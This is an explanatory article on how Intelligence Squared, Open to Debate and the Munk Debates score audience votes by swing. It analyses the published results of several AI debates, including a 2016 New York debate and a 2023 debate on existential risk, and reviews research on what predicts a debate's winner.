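# Audience votes at Intelligence Squared and Open to Debate, and what the swings in their AI debates show

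## How does the two-vote system pick a winner, and is it still used?

Intelligence Squared, which is British, and Open to Debate, which is American, became known for public debates in which the audience votes before and after the arguments. Two media entrepreneurs, Jeremy O'Grady and John Gordon, founded Intelligence Squared in London in 2002 as an events company. It licensed its name to independent organisations abroad, including Intelligence Squared U.S., a nonprofit that the philanthropist Robert Rosenkranz founded in New York in 2006. The American organisation renamed itself Open to Debate in April 2023. *Intelligence Squared U.S. Is Becoming "Open to Debate"* (2023), a press release from Shore Fire Media, described the new name as part of an effort against political polarisation. The London company kept the old name, and the two run separate programmes.

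John Donvan, a former ABC News journalist who moderates the American debates, said in WNYC's *Featuring 'Open to Debate'*, a May 2026 radio interview, that there had been close to 400 of them. AI has become a regular subject, and Donvan listed debates from the previous year on an AI investment bubble, AI weapons, chip sales to China, jobs, and whether dating an AI could be better than dating a human.

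### An evening, step by step

Both organisations took their format from the Oxford Union, the student debating society. An Oxford-style debate is a formal contest over one motion, the statement or question that the audience votes on. One side argues for the motion and the other against it, usually with two speakers each in the American series. Open to Debate's transcript of a 2016 debate in New York, on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence", shows the whole sequence of a debate.

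That evening opened with a short conversation about why the subject mattered. Rosenkranz brought up a Google program's victory over the world champion at the board game Go, and the jobs that AI might displace. Donvan then read out the motion and called the first vote. Audience members had about fifteen seconds to press a key on the keypad at their seat, choosing 1 for the motion, 2 against it, or 3 for undecided. Donvan introduced the four speakers after the vote, so it recorded what people thought after hearing the opening conversation but before either side had made its case.

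Three rounds followed. In the first, each speaker made an opening statement from the lectern. In the second, the speakers challenged one another and took questions from Donvan and the audience, who had to keep their questions under thirty seconds. In the third, each speaker had two minutes to close. The audience then voted again on the keypads, the count took a minute or two, and Donvan read out the results of both votes and named the winning side.

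When Donvan called the second vote, he told the audience it was time to learn "which side you feel has argued the best". However, the ballot offered the same three choices as before: for the motion, against it, or undecided. Listeners could not record that one side had argued better but that they still disagreed with it. Some may therefore have voted for the side that argued better rather than the side they agreed with, and the totals do not show how many.

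### The scoring rule

The winner is the side with the larger swing, which is a side's share of the second vote minus its share of the first, in percentage points. Write F for the share voting for the motion, A for the share against and U for the undecided, with 1 and 2 marking the first and second votes:

- swing of the side for the motion = F₂ − F₁
- swing of the side against the motion = A₂ − A₁

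Everyone who votes picks one of three options, so F₁ + A₁ + U₁ = 100 and F₂ + A₂ + U₂ = 100. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

(F₂ − F₁) + (A₂ − A₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = 0.

The three changes always sum to zero, so every point one side gains comes from the other side or from the undecided. Both sides can gain if enough undecided people make up their minds. Both can also lose if people leave less sure than they came, and then the side that loses less wins. Donvan usually said that victory goes to the team whose numbers "have changed the most", but a loss counts as a negative swing. Ties are rare. Donvan said in 2016 that the series had produced one in more than 100 debates.

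Here is an invented example. A hundred people debate whether to ban cars from their city centre.

| | First vote | Second vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| Against | 65 | 57 | −8 |
| Undecided | 15 | 8 | −7 |

The side for the ban wins by a wide margin, +15 to −8, and most of the room still opposes the ban.

Something very similar happened in a debate on psychedelic drugs, according to figures published by Open to Debate. Opposition to the motion rose from 11 percent to 30, while support fell from 74 percent to 62. Under the rule, the opponents, Jeffrey Lieberman and Kevin Sabet, won even though most of the audience still supported the motion. A headline that reports only who won such a debate could lead readers to assume that the audience agreed with the winner.

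Counting only the second vote would mostly measure the opinions the audience arrived with. *Winning a Debate*, a statistical analysis of 88 debates from the American series, found that the side with more support at the start generally also had more at the end. Scoring by swing removes most of that advantage and may even handicap the early favourite. A side that starts at 90 percent can gain at most 10 points, while its opponents can gain 90. The side for the motion started at 60 percent or higher in seven of the 88 debates and won only one of them. Seven debates is a small sample, though, and the analysis found no similar handicap when the side against the motion was the early favourite.

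### Net shift and gross switching

A swing is the net shift in a side's total, after moves in opposite directions cancel out. Gross switching is the share of the audience whose second vote differed from their first. The published totals give the net shift exactly but show very little about gross switching. Measuring that requires a switching table, which shows how many people moved from each first vote to each second vote. According to *Winning a Debate*, the American series has recorded these movements since 2012.

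Many switching tables fit the invented debate about cars. Two of them, labelled Room A and Room B, show how much they can differ.

| First vote → second vote | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| For → for | 20 | 8 |
| For → against | 0 | 11 |
| For → undecided | 0 | 1 |
| Against → for | 8 | 23 |
| Against → against | 57 | 40 |
| Against → undecided | 0 | 2 |
| Undecided → for | 7 | 4 |
| Undecided → against | 0 | 6 |
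| Undecided → undecided | 8 | 5 |
| **Everyone who switched** | **15** | **47** |

Both rooms start with 20 people for the ban, 65 against and 15 undecided, and finish at 35, 57 and 8, so the moderator would read out identical results. In Room A, fifteen people changed their vote, and all of them ended up on the winning side. In Room B, nearly half the audience changed, and the winning side lost twelve of its first twenty supporters. The same totals could come from any number of switchers from 15 to 78. At least 15 people must have switched, because the side for the ban grew by that many. No more than 78 could have, because with 65 of the hundred people voting against the ban the first time and 57 the second, at least 22 must have voted against it both times.

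*Winning a Debate* tries out a stricter test, in which a side wins only if it converts a larger fraction of both the opposing camp and the undecided than the other side does. If neither side manages both, nobody wins. By this test the side for the ban still wins Room A but loses Room B. In Room B it converted 23 of 65 opponents, or 35 percent, while the other side converted 11 of the ban's 20 supporters, or 55 percent, and also took more of the undecided, six against four. The official rule gives the side for the ban the victory in both rooms, because in Room B its lower conversion rate applied to a larger camp and so won over more people.

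In the real data, reversals like this occurred in only six of the 88 debates. One was a 2018 debate on the motion "Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous", which started with 57 percent of the audience for the motion and 25 percent against. The side for the motion converted 44 percent of its opponents and 39 percent of the undecided, while the side against converted 26 percent and 33 percent. But the side for the motion had more people to lose, so its converts from the other side made up 11 percent of the audience, while about 15 percent switched the other way. The side against gained ten points and officially won, while the side for the motion lost one point.

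The proportional test has its own bias, since sides that started with at least half the vote nearly always won under it. So the official rule is defensible, but when the first vote is lopsided, the choice of rule can matter as much as anything the speakers do.

Donvan once published part of a switching table in a blog post, Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern*, about the motion "Western Democracy is Threatening Suicide". Eight percent of the audience switched from supporting the motion to opposing it, and another 8 percent switched the other way. These switches cancelled out, so the undecided voters determined the result. Their share fell from 28 percent to 6, and most of them went to the side for the motion, which won. At least 38 percent of the audience voted differently the second time (the 16 percent who switched sides plus at least 22 percent who stopped being undecided).

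All of this assumes that the same people vote twice. If some leave at the interval or arrive late, the totals can move even though nobody has changed their mind. The Soho Forum, another American debate series that scores by the same rule, uses a voting app that discards the votes of anyone who votes only once, as its director Gene Epstein explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. Epstein believes that the vast majority vote sincerely, but concedes that people can game the system. The obvious way is for someone with a firm opinion to vote undecided or for the other side at the start and then vote honestly at the end, which a switching table would record as a conversion.

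### The end of the winner, and the return of the vote

The American series used the two-vote contest from its early years until the pandemic. According to *Debate Doesn't Have to Be Divisive*, an April 2023 column on Open to Debate's website, live events stopped in April 2020, but the series kept declaring winners until July 2022. Some live events had resumed by the time of the column, but the organisation did not intend to resume declaring winners.

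Clea Conner, then the chief executive, told the columnist that the win-or-lose format was getting in the way of the organisation's mission of promoting dialogue. Conner wanted another way to measure how debate opens minds, and the psychologist Adam Grant was helping to look for one. But the press release for the new name, issued the same month, still relied on the old audience votes for its claim that 32 percent of the audience, on average, changed their minds.

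Open to Debate brought back the live vote on October 20, 2025, at a debate on semiconductors that it staged with Bloomberg in London and released as *Is Europe Too Late to Compete in the Chip War?* (2025). The American nonprofit ran this event, not the London company. Podcast Reports' *Open To Debate Podcast* (2025), a blog post about the series, noted the vote's return and reported that the share answering "not too late" had risen from 25 percent to 58. The policy changed while Conner was still in charge, as Open to Debate named a new chief executive, Lia Matthow, only when it entered its twentieth-anniversary year. By its own count (2025), the organisation also held more live events in 2025 than ever before, which gave it more opportunities to hold a vote.

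Donvan confirmed the vote's return in the WNYC interview and gave two reasons. Debates without a vote had lost some energy because the speakers had nothing to compete for. The organisation also liked the data, which Donvan took as evidence that people were listening to the other side. Both motives are reasonable, though the first is about putting on a good show and has little to do with measuring opinion.

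The two votes and the comparison between them are back, at least at some events, but the formal declaration of a winner, which Conner objected to, may not be. A debate on May 18, 2026, about whether the US government should buy stakes in private companies, came close to the old format. In Open to Debate's *Transcript* of the event, Donvan tells the audience at the start that they will vote twice, that the results will show which side "has changed the most minds tonight", and that this makes the evening a friendly competition. But Open to Debate's *New This Week*, the newsletter that announced the recording, says only that the votes before and after may surprise listeners. Neither the newsletter nor the blog post on the chip debate names a winner. For a debate in February 2026, Politico reported only the closing vote, so no swing can be calculated.

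The London company has moved further from contested debates. It now holds formal debates only occasionally, and its programme consists mainly of interviews, panels, lectures and conversations, many built around a new book. When it relaunched its podcasts in October 2026, it devoted the main one to studio conversations with authors and thinkers and set up a second for recordings of its live talks.

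## How have audiences voted on AI motions?

AI debates are common, but few have published votes. Only one of the Intelligence Squared and Open to Debate AI debates described below, held in New York in 2016, has complete before-and-after figures. Another, from 2026, has only a closing vote. The table also includes a 2023 debate run by a different organisation, Canada's Munk Debates. It was the only one of the three votes to address existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

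| Debate | Position | First vote (%) | Second vote (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence" (Intelligence Squared U.S., 2016) | For | 30 | 59 | +29 |
| | Against | 41 | 30 | −11 |
| | Undecided | 29 | 11 | −18 |
| "Will AI Make Work Obsolete?" (Open to Debate, 2026) | Yes | none found | 21 | unknown |
| | No | none found | 62 | unknown |
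| "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, 2023) | For | 67 | 64 | −3 |
| | Against | 33 | 36 | +3 |

### The 2016 debate on the promise of AI

The New York debate took place on March 9, 2016, at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre. It was advertised with the question of whether the "Terminator" could become reality, but the four speakers spent most of the evening on jobs, who owns the technology, and whether a machine could have a mind.

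Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research and a pioneer of virtual reality, opened for the motion by conceding most of what its wording seemed to require him to argue. According to Open to Debate's transcript, he could not imagine any serious person opposing research on algorithms and information systems, and he had helped to build and sell such software. He objected to the storytelling around the research. Lanier argued that engineers cannot define "intelligent" or "conscious", so they cannot measure whether they have achieved either. A student had shown him an "intelligent" drinks machine that had elaborate software but was hard to use, and people could measure only how well it worked. Likewise, he argued, if a drone kills the wrong people, it makes no practical difference whether a clever algorithm chose badly or the machine malfunctioned.

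Lanier's other complaint was economic. Translation programs depend on examples taken from millions of human translators, most of whom do not know they are contributing. Treating the program as a free-standing mind hides those people, and Lanier thought it could cause unemployment that paying them would avoid. Lanier regarded the hope that AI will become conscious or make people immortal as a religion, which people are free to hold as long as they keep it separate from engineering, like church and state.

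Andrew Keen, an internet entrepreneur who wrote *The Internet Is Not the Answer*, argued on the same side that the problem was "the ideology around that technology". He said that Marx had been wrong to expect industrial machinery to free people from work, and that the internet had created new elites when enthusiasts had expected it to spread power more equally. He argued that a few profit-seeking companies would probably own AI too, and that it threatened the professions he called the backbone of the economy. He accepted that people might be able to trust AI one day, but said they could not yet.

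Martine Rothblatt, chief executive of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, argued against the motion and defended the most ambitious version of the promise, that engineers will replicate the human mind. Rothblatt said they would need to copy only what a mind does, not the brain's structure, just as aeroplanes fly without copying birds. Such a system could serve as a "mental wheelchair" for people with dementia. On safety, Rothblatt argued that people do not buy stoves that explode, and that hundreds of millions of users would likewise favour friendly AI over unfriendly AI, although some bad systems would still exist.

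Rothblatt's partner was James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes described AI as an extension of human intelligence and argued that voting against its promise meant voting against the promise of human reason. He said AI could make abundance possible, but taxing the rich and creating a basic income were political decisions. He also argued that pessimism in democracies would not stop authoritarian governments from using AI.

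The sharpest exchange was about work. Hughes believed that machines would eventually do every job better than people, and he welcomed this as long as governments supported everyone. Rothblatt denied that new technology causes mass unemployment, arguing that most people once worked on farms and few do now, yet more people have jobs than ever. Keen pointed out that the two partners were contradicting each other. Lanier disputed Hughes's premise. He said that translation companies still had to collect new human examples every day to keep up with current events, so translators were not obsolete, and a basic income would rest on pretending that they were.

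VICE's reporter arrived intending to vote against the motion but was among those who switched. The reporter found Lanier's point about human data persuasive and saw no research to support Hughes's claim that AI would bring abundance and leisure for all.

#### What the audience was voting on

Lanier and Keen narrowed the motion from AI to the culture and ideology around it, and their opponents largely accepted this. Hughes said the speakers had arrived at "an intelligible question", and that neither he nor Rothblatt wanted to defend the most extreme hyperbole. In closing, Keen told the audience again that they were voting on AI's promise, not on AI or its potential. Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* described the evening as basically a debate about whether AI was being oversold.

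This complicates the comparison between the two votes, because the audience cast the first on the motion's wording alone, before any speaker had narrowed its meaning. Someone who thought AI was useful but overhyped could have voted against the motion at the start and for it at the end without changing any opinion about AI. The 29-point gain therefore combines changes of opinion about AI with changes in how people understood the motion.

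The 59 percent result is also a poor measure of fear about existential risk, because no speaker sought votes by arguing that AI might escape human control. Donvan raised the subject late in the evening, quoting Elon Musk's remark that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Keen said that conscious robots were not impossible in the long run but that it was absurd to expect them within five or ten years, and he thought such speculation was unhealthy for the debate. Hughes considered a catastrophe a remote possibility that ordinary work on cybersecurity could help to prevent. Lanier thought a group of programmers could build something like the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films in a week-long workshop, but said it would just be a badly engineered machine.

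### The double negative and the online poll

A more basic problem was that the motion began with "Don't", so people who trusted the promise of AI had to vote against not trusting it. Donvan warned the audience before the first vote to be careful "because it's got a negative in it". But his explanation was also confusing. He told anyone who disagreed, who would "don't Don't or Trust", to press 2.

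The right key was much easier to choose at the second vote. Donvan repeated the warning and matched each key to one of the teams on stage, whom the audience had by then heard for more than an hour. Voters had no such guide the first time, and anyone who pressed the wrong key then had a good chance of pressing the right one at the second vote.

One audience member remembered the double negative causing confusion. In an account published by IEET, the institute that Hughes ran, the attendee suggested that some people might have voted against the motion at first because they thought they were voting against AI, then realized that they should vote for it. The attendee thought that Hughes and Rothblatt had argued better and was surprised that they lost, so was not a neutral witness. Still, Donvan's repeated warnings show that the risk of confusion was real.

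Simple arithmetic shows how much such mistakes could matter. Suppose that m percent of the audience distrusted the promise of AI all along, pressed 2 by mistake in the first vote, and correctly pressed 1 in the second. Each of them would count as a loss for one side and a gain for the other, although none had changed their mind. Without those mistakes, the swings would have been:

- side for the motion = 29 − m
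- side against the motion = −11 + m

If m were 11, the side against the motion would have had no net loss, and the winners' true gain would have been 18 points, all from the undecided. Hughes and Rothblatt would have deserved the win only if m exceeded 20, meaning that nearly half of the 41 percent who first voted against the motion had pressed the wrong key. That much confusion seems unlikely after an explicit warning, so Lanier and Keen probably did win, but perhaps by much less than the official margin.

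Mistakes in the opposite direction would have made the swing look too small, so m is the difference between the two kinds. It can't be calculated from the published totals, or even from a switching table, where a corrected mistake looks the same as a conversion. Only asking people why they had changed their vote could have separated the two. The same is true of the attendee's other suggestion, that some people gamed the vote.

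VICE also reported an online poll, which recorded 57 votes for the motion and 87 against, or 40 percent to 60. This reversed the majority in the hall, where about two thirds of those who took a side in the second vote were for the motion, although VICE called the online results "slightly different". The poll had only 144 votes, and VICE gave a single count, so we can't calculate an online swing. It is also unclear how many of the online voters had watched the whole debate. The poll is a reason not to generalise from the people in the hall, but it is too limited to show what a wider public thought.

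### AI debates since 2016

"Will AI Make Work Obsolete?" took place in Washington on February 25, 2026. Open to Debate's *Will AI Make Work Obsolete?* (2026) lists Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, and Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, on the yes side. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, and Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, argued no. Politico reported that 62 percent of the audience voted no at the end and 21 percent voted yes. The remaining 17 percent gave neither answer.

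Neither Politico's report nor Open to Debate's announcement includes a first vote, so the swing is unknown, and the lopsided closing vote alone doesn't show which side gained more.

"Obsolete" is also a strong claim. According to the announcement, even people on the no side might expect disruption in parts of the job market. An audience member could therefore expect AI to eliminate many jobs and still vote no. This result does not show that audiences have become less worried about work since the 2016 debate, when the winning side warned about job losses.

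For most of the other AI debates, no vote was found at all. Several fall between July 2022, when the American series stopped declaring winners, and October 2025, when it brought back the live vote:

- In September 2022, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution debated whether AI will do more harm than good. The transcript from Open to Debate (2022) shows that Donvan went straight to the speakers without calling a first vote, so there can be no swing.
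- "Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good?" followed in February 2023. The debate's page from Open to Debate (2023) has no result.
- In July 2025, the psychologist Thao Ha and Justin Garcia, director of the Kinsey Institute, debated whether dating an AI could be better than dating a human. They had a sold-out audience at the Comedy Cellar in New York, but Open to Debate's *Could Dating an AI Be Better Than Dating a Human?*, the newsletter about the event, mentions no vote.
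- The debate on AI weapons, released on October 9, 2025, asked whether a human should keep control of a weapon until impact or could let AI complete the mission. The description of Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025) gives no result.

Although the vote has returned, Open to Debate has not so far published AI results regularly. The listing for its April 2026 debate *Will the AI Bubble Burst?*, between the economic policy specialist Ryan Cummings and the venture capitalist Magnus Grimeland, includes no vote figures. The result of the debate on chip sales to China, if the audience voted, is also unknown. In November 2026, Open to Debate (2026) released debates on trusting AI agents with private information, on generative AI in college, and on political deepfakes, but its list of new releases does not include audience votes.

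No vote was found either for "Artificial Intelligence: The Risks Could Outweigh the Rewards". Intelligence Squared, the London company, held a panel discussion on AI as an existential threat, and its description of the event mentions neither a formal motion nor a vote. Some of these audiences may have voted without the organisers publishing the numbers alongside the debate. The available results are too few to show how audiences usually respond to AI debates.

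Outside the two organisations, Lanier was on the winning side again in a debate run by The Free Press, an American news outlet. According to *Watch a Free Press Debate on AI*, Lanier's team convinced 23 percent of the audience to switch to its side. Without the vote totals, it is unclear whether the 23 percent is a net gain or the share of people who switched. The two wins may owe as much to Lanier's experience as a debater as to the case against AI optimism.

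### The Munk Debate on existential risk

The Munk Debates also poll the audience twice and decide the winner by the swing. On June 22, 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, they held a debate on the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

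At the start, 67 percent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 percent against, which leaves no one undecided. In answer to a separate question, 92 percent said the debate might change their minds. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, called that extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

The voting system apparently broke down during the second vote, at the end of the evening, and the organisers later asked the audience to vote by email, according to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). It is not known how many did. The video of the debate ended with a result of 61 percent for and 39 percent against, a swing of six points to LeCun and Mitchell. The organisers later updated the result to 64 and 36, according to a reader who commented on von Wendt's post. The results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records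 a swing of −3 and a win for the side against the motion. Some accounts, including a post on the blog Global Nerdy, put the winners' gain at four points, and rounding may explain the difference.

A difference in response rates could have produced the whole three-point swing, because the first vote came from the people in the hall and the second from whoever answered an email. If nobody had changed their mind, but 50 percent of the motion's opponents and only 44 percent of its supporters had replied, the result would still have been 64 to 36. LeCun and Mitchell won on the official count, but the swing is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone.

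The real shift could also have been larger. After the voting system failed, the audience voted by show of hands, and von Wendt counted the hands of the people visible behind the stage. They were almost evenly split. Griffiths's comments also suggested to him that there was no clear majority in the hall. Von Wendt openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark and had expected them to win easily, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain his count. But the people behind the stage were only a small part of the audience, and nobody knows how they had voted at the start.

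Munk Debates (2023) summarised a news report on the event by saying that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That confuses the net shift with the share of people who changed sides. Even if the same people had voted both times, anywhere from 3 to 69 percent of them could have changed sides to move the result from 67–33 to 64–36.

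## What makes an audience swing?

At a 2016 debate in New York, the side that distrusted the promise of AI gained 29 points. Whether that is a large swing depends on how far audiences usually move. Lee Drutman, a political scientist, obtained the producers' figures for the 119 debates the American series had held since 2006.

### How large is a typical swing?

In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, Drutman (2016) left out undecided voters. For each vote he took the share of decided voters who backed the motion, F/(F + A), and subtracted the first share from the second. If an audience starts at 30 for, 30 against and 40 undecided and ends at 45, 45 and 10, the measured swing is zero, because the undecided split evenly between two equal sides.

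On average, the measure moved 10.3 points towards the winner. Drutman measured every shift towards whichever side won, so the average would be above zero even if audiences moved at random. The average shows how much votes move, but not whether the better case tends to win.

Among audience members who had decided, support for the motion in the 2016 AI debate rose from 42.3 percent (30 percent of the whole audience, with 71 percent decided) to 66.3 percent (59 percent, with 89 percent decided). That 24-point shift is more than twice the average and well above the median for debates on science and technology. Science and technology had the highest median shift of Drutman's five categories, at 15.3 points, and politics had the lowest, at 7.6.

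Drutman suggested two related reasons for the difference. Audiences probably know least about science and technology, so they have more to learn and fewer firm opinions. These subjects also overlap least with party politics, so people can't simply follow their party. Both reasons could explain the swing in the 2016 AI debate, but so could the confusing "Don't" in the motion. If 11 percent of the audience had pressed the wrong key in the first vote, the true starting point would have been 41 percent for and 30 percent against, and the shift would have been about 8.5 points, which is below average.

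The subject of a debate is also a poor predictor of its result. The three largest swings on Drutman's list were in "Men Are Finished" (46 points), "Ration End-of-Life Care" (38) and "Ban College Football" (37), none of which is mainly about technology.

### How many people change their minds?

Drutman's figures are net shifts, as he acknowledged. Open to Debate has used gross switching to show that debate works, but descriptions of its figure differ. In a 2023 press release, Shore Fire Media said that an average of 32 percent of the audience changed their mind "from one side to the other". Open to Debate's profile on Idealist, a site for nonprofit jobs, gives the same percentage but says only that people change their mind "on contentious topics", which could include people who arrived undecided.

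Clea Conner gave different numbers in an earlier interview with a magazine for event organisers. According to Palmer, in *How to Use Debate to Boost Audience Engagement*, Conner said that an average of 47 percent had shifted their opinion over more than 170 debates, and that another 39 percent "actually changed sides".

Switching tables can test these claims. Enough of the table is public to work out both kinds of change for two debates, one from John Donvan's blog post and one from Dylan Potter O'Connell's *Winning a Debate*.

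| Motion | Went from one side to the other (% of audience) | Changed their vote in any way (% of audience) |
|---|---|---|
| "Western Democracy is Threatening Suicide" | 16 | 38 to 50 |
| "Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous" | about 26 | about 43 |

In both debates, fewer than 32 percent of voters switched sides, but more than 32 percent changed their vote in any way. Two debates can't establish an average, but these two don't support the press release's wording.

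Conner's figures are harder to believe. If the 47 and 39 percent are separate groups, 86 percent of a typical audience voted differently the second time. If the 39 percent are part of the 47, only 8 percent moved into or out of the undecided group, yet the undecided share fell by 22 points in the democracy debate and by 18 in the 2016 AI debate. The two percentages may have different bases, such as all voters for one and only some voters for the other, but Palmer's article doesn't explain how they were calculated.

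Conner also compared these numbers with the 5 percent of voters who changed their minds after a 2016 presidential debate. That comparison makes the series look more persuasive than it is, because most people are much more firmly attached to a candidate than to a motion they may have first read that evening.

A big swing can happen without anyone switching sides. The totals in the 2016 AI debate would have been the same if all of the 29 percent who were undecided had joined the side for the motion and 11 percent of the audience had moved from opposing it to undecided.

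### Do the speakers' words predict the winner?

Two research teams studied debate transcripts to explain the swings. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), Zhang, Kumar and colleagues examined 108 American debates from 2006 to 2015 to see whether winners spend their time on their own points or on their opponents'.

They first identified each side's talking points, defined as the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from the other side's. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", these included "debt" and "boomer" for one side and "volunteer" for the other. Both sides used their own talking points less once the open discussion began. The drop was slightly larger for the winners, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

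The clearer result was that winners took up more of their opponents' words than losers did (p < 0.01). A word counted if one side introduced it during the discussion and the other side then used it at least twice, and there were about ten such words in a debate. Winners usually took up a word to disagree. When one side called millennials "digital natives", for example, its opponents replied that members of Generation X had founded the companies that made them so. Three people read a sample of 50 such words in context and judged that opponents had challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in seven, with four cases unclear. In the other 13, the two sides were using the word for different ideas, so the measure is rough.

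Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a statistical model could use these patterns to predict the winners of debates left out of its training data. The model was right 63 percent of the time, or 65 percent when it used only the most informative patterns. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and a model based on the audience's laughter and applause was right 60 percent of the time. The test covered 105 debates, after the researchers removed three ties (Donvan had counted only one). The best version therefore predicted about 68 debates correctly, compared with 52 or 53 for guessing.

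*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) used 118 debates, including nearly all of the same ones, to separate what speakers said from how they said it. The researchers' software divided each debate into about 14 topics and labelled each topic strong or weak for each side, based on the kinds of language that tended to go with winning in other debates. For instance, in a debate on abolishing the death penalty, it rated the execution of innocent people as a strong topic for the abolitionists and a weak one for their opponents.

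With these labels, the model picked 73.7 percent of winners. Without them, using only the other measures of language, such as word choice, emotion, questions and replies to opponents, it picked 66.1 percent, or nine fewer debates out of 118. The 73.7 percent was the best result from several versions of the model, and the worst was 67.8 percent. The versions differed in technical choices that the researchers had no strong reason to make one way or the other.

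"Strong" in this model means persuasive to the audience, so concluding from the model alone that the better arguments won would be circular. In a separate check, three people rated the topics in 20 debates without knowing who had won. On average, they rated 44.4 percent of topics as strong for the winners and 30.1 percent as strong for the losers, which suggests that content matters as well as delivery. However, the raters often disagreed, with agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were also judging how strong an argument seemed, not whether it was true.

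Neither study shows that a speaker could win by copying the winners, because the researchers could not rerun a debate with only one thing changed. A well-prepared team might answer its opponents more often but also be more convincing for other reasons, such as a stronger case or a better manner.

A predictor can also do well without measuring merit. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 written debates from the website debate.org, and it matched the audience's choice of winner in 86 percent of them. But a rule that always picked the side that went last was right 68 percent of the time.

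### The advantage of starting behind

There is good reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' assumption that scoring by swing separates the speakers' performance from the opinions people arrived with. For *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson charted the results of 27 Intelligence Squared debates and found that the side with less support at the start almost always gained. Hanson guessed that giving a view half of a long, high-profile event makes it seem closer to half right. He concluded that the favourites should refuse to debate if they can keep the refusal private.

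Bryan Caplan, another economist, complained about the scoring after winning a debate on immigration. In a post for Econlib (2020), he wrote that someone who defends "a position no one initially agrees with" cannot lose. He is right that starting with little support is an advantage, but his claim is slightly too strong. A side that starts with no support can't lose any, yet it still loses the debate if most of the undecided join its opponents.

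A simple model shows how large this advantage is. Suppose there are no undecided voters, a share p of the audience supports the motion, and each side loses the same fraction r of its supporters to the other. Neither side is more persuasive than the other. The new share for the motion is

p′ = p − rp + r(1 − p) = p − r(2p − 1)

At the Munk Debate on existential risk, the majority started with 67 percent of the vote (p = 0.67), so it would drop by 34r points if a share r of each side switched. The official three-point drop requires r = 3/34, or about 9 percent. Roughly six percent of the audience would have left the majority and three percent would have joined it, giving the official result of 64 to 36. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell could therefore have won without being more persuasive than Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark.

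The same model can't explain every result. Rearranging the equation gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

so the majority's lead over an even split shrinks but never disappears unless each side loses half its supporters. If the hall really was almost evenly divided at the end of the Munk Debate, as one viewer's count of raised hands suggested, equal persuasion is not a plausible explanation.

It doesn't explain much of the 2016 AI vote either. The motion began only 11 points behind, so if each side had lost 9 percent of its supporters to the other, the motion would have gained only one point. If the 18 percent who stopped being undecided had then split evenly, the result would have been about 40 for and 49 against, but it was 59 to 30. Something else moved that audience, perhaps the arguments, the narrower meaning the speakers gave the motion, or the double negative.

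A 2019 debate in San Francisco had a much more lopsided start. Intelligence Squared U.S. produced it for IBM, whose AI system, Project Debater, argued for subsidising preschools against the champion debater Harish Natarajan. At the start, 79 percent of the audience supported the subsidies and 13 percent opposed them. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *An autonomous debating system* that this left the system only 21 percent of the audience to convince, while Natarajan had 87 percent. Support for the subsidies fell to 62 percent and Natarajan won. If the two sides had been equally persuasive, each would have had to win over about a quarter of the other's supporters to produce that drop. That many people probably didn't switch, so Natarajan probably was more convincing, but the score exaggerates the difference.

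The larger datasets only partly support the model. If both sides always lost the same fraction, the less popular side would benefit whatever the subject. Drutman found that popular positions tended to lose ground, especially on science and technology, but on politics and economics a popular position was about as likely to gain as an unpopular one. *Winning a Debate* separately examined the 11 debates in which the side for the motion started with at least 55 percent. That side did worse in those debates than in the others, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 200 times. But O'Connell chose the cut-off after looking at the data, which makes the result weaker evidence.

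### Why are so many people undecided?

Alex Tabarrok, a colleague of Hanson and Caplan, thought the underdog's advantage was strange, and explained why in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). If the two teams are evenly matched on average, each should win about half the time, and an audience that arrives split 30 to 70 should on average leave split 30 to 70. Someone who can predict that a debate will make them more sympathetic to a view already has a reason to be more sympathetic now. In probability theory, a rational person's current belief equals the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after seeing the evidence.

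Tabarrok rejected the equal-fraction model because it implies that opinion should drift towards an even split, whereas people often reach a consensus. He suspected that "the undecided are lying". Their numbers fell in every debate he looked at, usually by a lot. He doubted that 30 percent of an audience could have no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, and doubted even more that people whom ten years of arguments had failed to convince would mostly make up their minds on the same evening.

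The argument is weaker than it looks, because a ballot records which side someone is on but not how sure they are. Suppose a hundred people all think a motion is 60 percent likely to be true, so they all vote for it. The debate then moves half of them to 80 percent and half to 40. The average belief is still 60 percent, as the theory requires, but support has fallen from 100 votes to 50. Rational voters can therefore swing predictably against a popular motion if many of its supporters were only mildly convinced. Undecided people can become decided in the same way, when new arguments move them away from the middle in either direction.

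People who lean one way may also answer "undecided" in good faith. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias suggested that some people follow a social convention of appearing impartial until they have heard both sides, so they may think "undecided" is the proper answer before a debate.

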